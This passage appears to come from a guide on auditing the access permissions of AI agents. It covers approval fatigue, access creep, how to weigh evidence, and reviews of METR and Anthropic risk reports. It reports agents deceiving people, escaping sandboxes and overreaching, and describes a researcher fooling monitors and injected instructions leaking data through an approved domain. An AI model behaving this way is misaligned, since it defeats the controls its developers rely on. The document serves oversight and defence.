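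Narrower access can also mean that people are asked to approve more actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people could avoid repeated requests by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on automated review, and some set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

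The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. They did not reliably save time once Yan included setup time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted. Engineers may do better on systems they know, but a recommendation to "require approval" can add work without adding much protection.

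### Measuring the cost of a recommendation

The auditor can measure these costs by comparing the agent's work before and after a change, or with a trial on copies of the systems:

| Cost | Measure |
|---|---|
| False denials | Share of legitimate requests refused, and share of tasks with at least one such refusal |
| Delay | Median time from a refusal to a decision, and the time for the slowest 5% |
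| Burden on staff | Prompts per task, and minutes spent answering them |
| Lost work | Fall in the success rate, and rise in the cost per successful task |
| Workarounds | Use of broader credentials, or of modes that skip the checks, after the change |

False denials need to be measured both per request and per task, because a low rate per request can still affect many tasks. If errors are independent, an agent that makes 50 harmless calls per task would be falsely blocked at least once in about 18% of tasks (1 − 0.996⁵⁰) at Anthropic's rate of 0.4% per call. That is close to the 21% of tasks from which Noyan's classifier withheld something. The consequences differ, though, because an agent can often work around one blocked command but can't do without a credential it needs.

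*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses similar measures for a system that asks people to confirm risky actions. With simulated approvers, agents completed all 97 legitimate tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. When AI models acted as the approvers, they refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Most of those refusals came from an artefact in the test material, and without it the rate was about 2%. An auditor should read a sample of refusals before attributing them all to the policy.

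Suppose the auditor proposes a narrower token for an agent and replays 300 past tasks that succeeded. With the new token, 12 fail. The auditor also replays them with the old token, because agents don't behave the same way every time, and 5 fail. The narrower token probably causes about 7 of the failures, or 2.3% of the tasks. If all 7 tasks need access to the same repository, restoring that access may prevent nearly all of these failures. The auditor and the developer should agree beforehand on how many extra failures are acceptable, and weigh them against the reduction in possible harm.

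### How access grows back

Even well-chosen limits on access tend to loosen over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a role with broad read access because it is quick to set up. The team later adds write access so the agent can fix the problems it finds, but doesn't redesign the role. Teams also grant administrator rights to get a pilot working and never remove them.

Each new integration gives an agent more access, which it can combine with the access it already has. Someone who reviews only the newest connection before approving it can miss what the agent could now do with email, files, tickets and code together.

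Staff can also widen access one prompt at a time. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, as of June 2026. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were as broad as the "python" rules at OpenAI. Auto mode ignores such rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

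Interruptions contribute to this growth. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what people trust an agent to do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so permission systems should not treat it as a stable preference.

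Growth in access is easiest to count when it comes from temporary grants. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. A developer that makes ten temporary grants a month will have about ten open at any time if each expires after a month, but 120 open after a year if they don't expire and nobody removes them.

### Owners, expiry dates and new reviews

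Every exception should have a record of its owner, its approver, the exact actions and resources it covers, the reason for it, and its expiry date. The server should enforce that date, because a calendar reminder is easy to ignore. Each renewal should require a new approval. Repeated renewals suggest that the agent's normal permissions no longer match its work.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that suggests changes to an agent's baseline permissions. If the agent has needed the same extra permission in most of its recent tasks, the system suggests adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides. It also suggests removing permissions the agent hasn't used. The owner still has to review the total, because additions that are each reasonable can accumulate into excess access.

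Other changes should trigger a new review even if no exception is involved:

| Change | Where it appears | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Deployment records | Whether the agent uses its existing access in new ways |
| New tool or integration | Tool configuration | The new permissions, and what they allow in combination |
| New kind of task | Recent assignments, compared with the written purpose | Which permissions the agent now needs, and which it no longer does |
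| Owner leaves or changes teams | Staff records | Who takes over the account, or whether to close it |

Microsoft calls for mandatory re-approval when an agent's workflow changes materially. A new model should also require re-approval, because Anthropic's incident-response agent found a new route to a code change after a model upgrade, even though its permissions had not changed. For agents that could do serious damage, the deployment system can block the changed version until somebody records a review. For other agents, a review within a week or so may be enough, because delaying every upgrade would give teams a reason to avoid the process.

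An agent's access can grow without triggering a review. For example, a token for "all repositories" also covers any repository created later. The developer can catch this growth by comparing the total severity weight of each agent's permissions with the previous month's total and investigating any increase that no approval explains.

Rehearsing revocation also helps. Microsoft recommends that the rehearsal include disabling an agent's identity and undoing common mistakes. A rehearsal can reveal that a second system has been using the same account, which is much better to discover then than during an attack.

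## Deciding what the evidence shows

By the end of the fieldwork, the auditor may have a policy, interview notes, exported settings, logs and test results that conflict, and must decide which to rely on. For example, an agent may be read-only under the policy but have a token that allows writing, and the engineer who set it up may not remember the policy or the token's settings.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

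The table runs from the weakest evidence that a limit works to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | What the developer intends | Whether anyone put it into effect |
| Interview | How staff think the system works, and why they granted access | Whether they are right |
| Configuration export | Which permissions an identity had on one date | Whether the server enforces them |
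| Server logs | Which requests succeeded or failed | What would have happened to requests nobody made |
| Live test | Whether a particular request succeeds now | Other requests and other dates |
| Independent repeat | Whether other people get the same result with their own tools | Anything that both tests left out |

A rough calculation shows how far apart the ends of the table are. The auditor asks how much more likely the evidence would be if access were properly limited than if it were not:

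Likelihood ratio = P(evidence if limited) / P(evidence if not limited)

Odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose 95% of developers with sound limits publish a least-privilege policy, and so do 80% of developers without them. Developers with sound limits are then only about 1.2 times as likely to publish one, so finding a policy would raise an auditor's confidence that the limits are sound from 50% to 54%. Now suppose the auditor sends 59 randomly chosen forbidden requests and the server refuses them all. This result is certain if every limit works, but has only a 5% chance if one forbidden request in twenty would get through. It is therefore about 20 times as likely if the limits work, and raises the auditor's confidence from 50% to 95%. Nobody has measured the two percentages for policies, but the refusals would be stronger evidence than a policy under any plausible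 values.

A developer's statement about its safeguards may prove little, even if the developer believes it. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed real-time classifiers among the company's protections against biological weapons. Anthropic presumably believed what it wrote, but according to The Next Web, those classifiers were off for contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, including when the report came out.

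Interviews have the same weakness. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey covered what models can do, but engineers' opinions about what an agent can access deserve similar caution.

The most useful source of evidence depends on the question. To measure excess access, a configuration export is more useful than a live test, because it lists thousands of permissions and a test covers one. To find out what access an agent needs, the auditor has to ask the engineers who assign its work. A source that is usually weak can also provide strong evidence that a limit on access doesn't hold. If an engineer mentions that everyone on the team uses the administrator key, the auditor has good reason to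 believe it and can probably confirm it within minutes.

Several weak sources that agree may count as only one piece of evidence if they share an origin. Anthropic's staff believed that certain test machines had no internet access, and they told Claude the same in its instructions. Both the belief and the instructions were wrong because they rested on the same misunderstanding. Before counting a policy, an interview and a questionnaire answer as three pieces of evidence, the auditor should ask where the person behind each one got the information.

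### What would answer the audit's three questions

| Question | Supports "appropriately limited" | Refutes it | Leaves it undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system have more access than its work requires? | Its effective access closely matches a list of needs that engineers drew up from its tasks | A dangerous permission that no task needs | An export that covers only some systems, or needs inferred from past use |
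| Does low risk justify broad access? | No low-tier credential leads to a serious harm, and the rating is newer than the current model | A low-tier credential with an unprotected path to a high-tier asset | A rating based on the system's purpose, or a safeguard with an unknown miss rate |
| Do the limits hold as systems change? | The servers refuse a varied sample of forbidden requests, and again after an upgrade | A forbidden request that succeeds | Settings without tests, or tests on a copy that may differ from the live system |

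One counterexample can refute the claim that a developer's systems have only the permissions they need, but supporting it takes evidence about nearly everything the claim covers. Almost every system has some unneeded permission, so this standard could be impossibly strict. The auditor and the developer should therefore agree beforehand how much excess is too much. For example, an agent should fail the audit if it has an unnecessary right to delete the training code, but not if its only unnecessary right is to read public documentation.

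The auditor must be willing to publish "undecided" as a result. Otherwise a developer that withholds its records could get a better result than one that opens them and reveals a fault. Under NIST's assessment guide, "other than satisfied" can mean either that the assessor found a fault or that the assessor could not get enough information. It is more useful to report the two separately and give the reason for an undecided result, such as a refused request, a missing log or too few tests, because each problem has a different remedy.

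### Why an absence of incidents is weak evidence

If a developer reports that none of its agents has ever misused its access, this may be only weak evidence that their access is limited. Suppose an agent with a dangerous permission has a 2% chance of misusing it in any year, and the company would notice half of such cases. The chance of a year with no known incident is then 99%, compared with 100% if the agent did not have the permission. The likelihood ratio is 1.01, so a year with no known incident barely changes the probability that the agent has the permission.

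A clean year is also compatible with a fair number of incidents. If they happen at random and the company detects a share d of them, then after a year with none detected

95% upper bound on the true rate = 3/d per year

A company that detects half of its incidents can rule out only a rate above six a year.

Few companies know their d. Partial log coverage lowers it, and so does misuse that looks legitimate in the logs. In its post on containing Claude, Anthropic explains that once hostile text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. Searches can also miss incidents. The July review that missed a fourth incident relied on an AI agent's search, partly for speed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Mowshowitz seems right to object to Anthropic's confidence that it would notice seriously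 misbehaving models, since the company discovered the earlier incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

In another search, Anthropic scanned transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Among evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Someone reviewing incidents could reasonably call this a good result, but in an access audit each misconfiguration would be a finding.

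A clean record is stronger evidence if the agent had many chances to do harm and someone has measured how reliably its monitors detect that harm. Suppose an agent completed 10,000 tasks during which it could have deleted production data, and its monitors catch 95% of planted deletions. If they caught no real ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agent does this in fewer than about 1 in 3,200 tasks. That is useful evidence about how this model behaves, but it doesn't show that the agent needs the permission, and it no longer applies once the developer changes the model.

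### A finding without any misuse

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe how an audit flagged unnecessary access that nobody had exploited. They deployed agents to run "Know Your Customer" checks, in which a financial company verifies its customers' identities, for a consumer credit product. About four in five checks finished the same day, compared with several days when done by hand.

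In a regulated business like this, every person or program that handles customers' financial data needs an entry in the company's identity system, and auditors expect evidence that somebody reviews each one's access. The agents needed service accounts or similar machine credentials, but the identity system had no process for limiting such an account to one agent's function. By default, the agents ran on production-level accounts with far more permissions than any single task required.

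Access reviews found grants that no role justified. The reviews were designed for employees with defined job duties and did not fit agents with narrow, temporary tasks. Guda and colleagues call such unjustified grants a control failure that leads to adverse audit findings even if no attack has occurred. They are right, because the standard required a reason for each grant and these grants had none.

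An auditor should still distinguish a missing justification from excess access. An agent may need a permission that nobody has documented, and a manager could pass a careless review by writing "required for agent operations" beside every permission without removing any. In this case, the permissions lacked a justification and also exceeded what the tasks required.

The deployment's logs had a related fault. They recorded the agents' tool calls, but nobody could trace those calls to customer cases. Internal audit, not simulated attacks, revealed this. An AI developer's logs could easily have the same fault, recording that an agent restarted a training job but not which assignment led it to do so. An auditor could then establish that the agent used the permission, but not whether it needed to.

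This is one deployment, described by people who worked on it, so it can't show how common such findings are. AI developers also rarely have a regulator that asks them to justify each grant, so their auditors have to take the criterion from the developer's own policy or an outside standard such as AC-6.

### A model finding

Suppose the agent that repairs tests and updates documentation, with a token covering 200 repositories, belongs to a developer that has adopted AC-6. The auditor could write up its power to delete things as follows:

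| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | AC-6 allows an agent only the access its assigned tasks need. The auditor and the developer agreed before the audit to judge this agent by its two duties, repairing tests and updating documentation. |
| Condition | On 1 December, the agent's token allowed it to delete branches and whole repositories in all 200 repositories. The auditor found no assignment that requires this. |
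| Evidence | The token's settings, exported that day. A random sample of 60 assignments, none of which needed deletion. A live test in which the server let the auditor delete a disposable repository using the agent's token. Server logs for 90 days, with no deletions by the agent. |
| Consequence | The agent, or anyone who obtained its token, could delete any of the 200 repositories without approval. Five of them hold training or monitoring code. |
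| Confidence | High that the permission exists and works. Moderate that the agent does not need it, because a rare assignment might. The audit did not estimate the chance of misuse. |

The export and the live test support the condition, and the sample of assignments supports the judgement about need. The logs add little, and the other evidence would be enough to support the finding without them.

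Splitting the confidence statement lets the developer see what to dispute. The developer could rebut the finding by producing an assignment that requires deletion, or show that backups would make the consequence less serious. Pointing out that the agent has never deleted anything would not rebut the finding, which already includes that fact.

In an audit finding, "could delete any of 200 repositories" is better than "poses a significant security risk" because an engineer can check it. Any remedy the auditor recommends belongs in a separate paragraph, so that a disagreement about the remedy doesn't turn into one about the facts.

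### What METR found at four companies

Much of the public record on internal agents comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's questions and let it read their internal models' raw reasoning. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and it wrote the public report from what remained.

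METR also ran its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own evaluations. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached, for example by breaking out of sandboxes or using resources they were not supposed to have.

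METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had prioritized shutting it down.

This conclusion is only indirect evidence about permissions. An agent that starts a rogue deployment needs computing power and a way to launch other agents, so METR evidently thought it plausible that some agents could obtain both without approval. But the report's executive summary does not list the permissions of any agent at the four companies or compare them with the agents' work. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the summary doesn't show whose agents had the broadest access.

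The evidence behind the conclusion varies in strength. METR tested what the models could do, which is strong evidence about capability. It relied mostly on what the companies told it about their internal controls, except at Anthropic, where a METR researcher attacked the monitoring from inside. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR notes that monitors able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attack almost immediately, so it thought the models of the time would find it very hard to disable the monitors. For an access auditor, the exercise shows that this monitoring was not a hard limit in March, but leaves open how well it worked against real agents.

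METR discloses that any company in the pilot could leave silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether others started and dropped out. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR noted this only where it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and these compromises may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. But they mean that the absence of criticism of a company's permissions is not evidence that the permissions were sound.

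The findings have also aged, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which could show whether the companies' controls had kept up with the newer models. The exercise would be more useful to an access auditor if METR also asked each company for a dated export of its agents' permissions.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports disclose

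Anthropic's February report describes the company's internal use of AI in more detail than a policy statement would. According to the report, Anthropic was deploying Claude Opus 4.6 widely in research, model training, security and product safeguards, "in settings both with and without human operators". The report lists internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits as the main protections against sabotage by the model, and rates the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

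This shows that Claude worked in sensitive areas, sometimes unattended, but not what it could do there. "Used in security" could mean reading alerts or changing firewall rules. Anthropic treats oversight as decisive, writing that serious harm would be highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little human oversight, depending on the models' goals and how closely the company monitored them.

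The August report raises the equivalent rating from "very low" to "low". It has separate sections on sandboxing during training and evaluations, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes and blocking classifiers for internal deployments, followed by one on important limitations. Readers need those limitations as well as the list of controls because, as Charnock and colleagues observe, Anthropic sandboxes only some of its internal agents.

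In August, Anthropic claimed that catastrophic harm arising from internal use is "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from known misalignment or from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Its argument does not depend mainly on narrow permissions. As Mowshowitz summarises part of the reasoning, a model would have to think at length about causing such harm, and Anthropic would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz doubts this. Even if Anthropic is right, the argument would support a low estimate of catastrophic risk. It would not show that any agent's access matches its task, because a harmless model could still have far too many permissions.

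Both reports have gaps that matter to an auditor. One entry in the February report's table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers don't know its subject. In August, Anthropic published Claude's own review of the risk assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the review suggests that the company redacted an item in full, and he points to the section on how Anthropic evaluated its automated offline monitoring. If the item was there, the missing material concerns the strength of a safeguard that Anthropic relies on heavily. Security may well justify the redaction, but an outside reader still has to mark the safeguard's effectiveness as undecided.

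Members of Congress have asked for some of the missing information. A follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Because this question is about effective access, Anthropic could answer it much better with a configuration export and traced access paths than with another written description.

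### What reviewers could check from documents

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show how much a review depends on what the reviewers can see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and other material from the company. METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, though it wanted more analysis in places. Because METR had the unredacted version, it could also describe what Anthropic had removed from the public one, which ordinary readers could not check.

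Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the internal version of the August Risk Report for their October review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not shape the result, but it doesn't add to what the reviewers could observe.

The reviewers could check from the document alone whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it described, whether its definitions stayed consistent, and whether it took its stated limitations seriously. They could not compare a sandbox's description with its settings or send a forbidden request, so their review does not settle any of the three audit questions. This is not a fault in the review, since they were not auditing permissions.

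METR had much more material for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Reviewers with only a document could have questioned the reasoning about that threshold, but they would have had little basis for judging for themselves whether the models had crossed it.

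More data did not remove the uncertainty. In the accompanying assessment, METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The results of an access audit should be easier to interpret, because auditors can test directly whether a server accepts a request to delete a repository, while how much AI speeds up research has to be estimated.

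### The case that other safeguards are enough

In reply, developers can reasonably argue that an agent's permissions are only one layer of security and should be judged together with the sandboxes, reviews and monitors around them. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic describes hard access and identity boundaries, automated reviews before and after code reaches production, and human checks where they matter most. Clinton gives similar reasons for letting an internal agent write more than half of the code that staff submit for review. The agent works in temporary virtual machines separated from production keys and accounts, and a person reviews each change before it takes effect.

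The argument is strongest where a safeguard blocks the particular harm that the permission allows. If an agent can propose any change to the code but can't release it, broad write access is much less dangerous than the token settings suggest. Code review, however, does nothing about an agent that leaks what it reads. The auditor therefore has to match each safeguard with a harm and ask for evidence that it works:

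| Safeguard | Harm it could prevent | Evidence that would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from production keys | Direct damage to production | Requests to production from inside the virtual machine, using every credential available there, all fail |
| Human review of code | Release of harmful changes | Reviewers who don't know about the test stop a high share of planted faults |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Leaks | A harmless file cannot leave, even through an allowed domain to an outside account |
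| Monitoring | Harm that builds up over time | A measured delay between a planted event and somebody stopping the agent |

The separation from production keys is probably the easiest claim to verify, because the auditor can directly test the settings it depends on. Clinton's claim about outgoing traffic needs more care, because a filter based only on domains would not support it. He writes that if an agent can contact only domains the company has chosen, "there is nowhere attacker-controlled to send anything", but the attack on Claude Cowork, which Anthropic had reported two months earlier, went through an approved domain.

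For monitoring, speed matters as much as detection. Clinton cites a survey in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, which he considers far too slow for agents. He expected any unusual behaviour by Anthropic's incident-response agent to come to light within minutes. An auditor can test this by planting a harmless but suspicious action and timing the response. The measured time should run until somebody reads the alert, even if that is the next morning.

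A safeguard's failure rate also depends on how many chances an attacker gets. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% with 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. The lower figure would understate the risk for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day.

Developers may also overestimate how much protection several layers give together. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their failures are unrelated, all three miss only 0.1%:

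Combined miss rate = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions and they all miss the same ones, the combined miss rate is still 10%. Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggests some overlap. Human testers rejected only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall rate, so those commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too. To support a claim about layers, a developer would have to test them together and report the actions that got past all of them.

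One safeguard can weaken another. The virtual machine that isolates Claude Cowork also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers, so administrators had to rely on event logs they could retrieve afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. It also found that the standard isolation software it used was dependable, while a proxy it built itself failed, so an auditor with little time should start with the parts the developer wrote.

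None of these tests requires the developer to give up broad access. If someone outside the team runs them on the live systems, repeats them after a model upgrade and gets good results, the auditor can reasonably accept more access than the agent's tasks need, for the harms that the tests covered. Clinton describes the safeguards and the reasoning behind them but reports no such tests. His account makes it plausible that the safeguards adequately offset broad access at Anthropic. Under the ranking above, it is still a statement by the developer, and an auditor who had nothing else would have to record the question as undecided.
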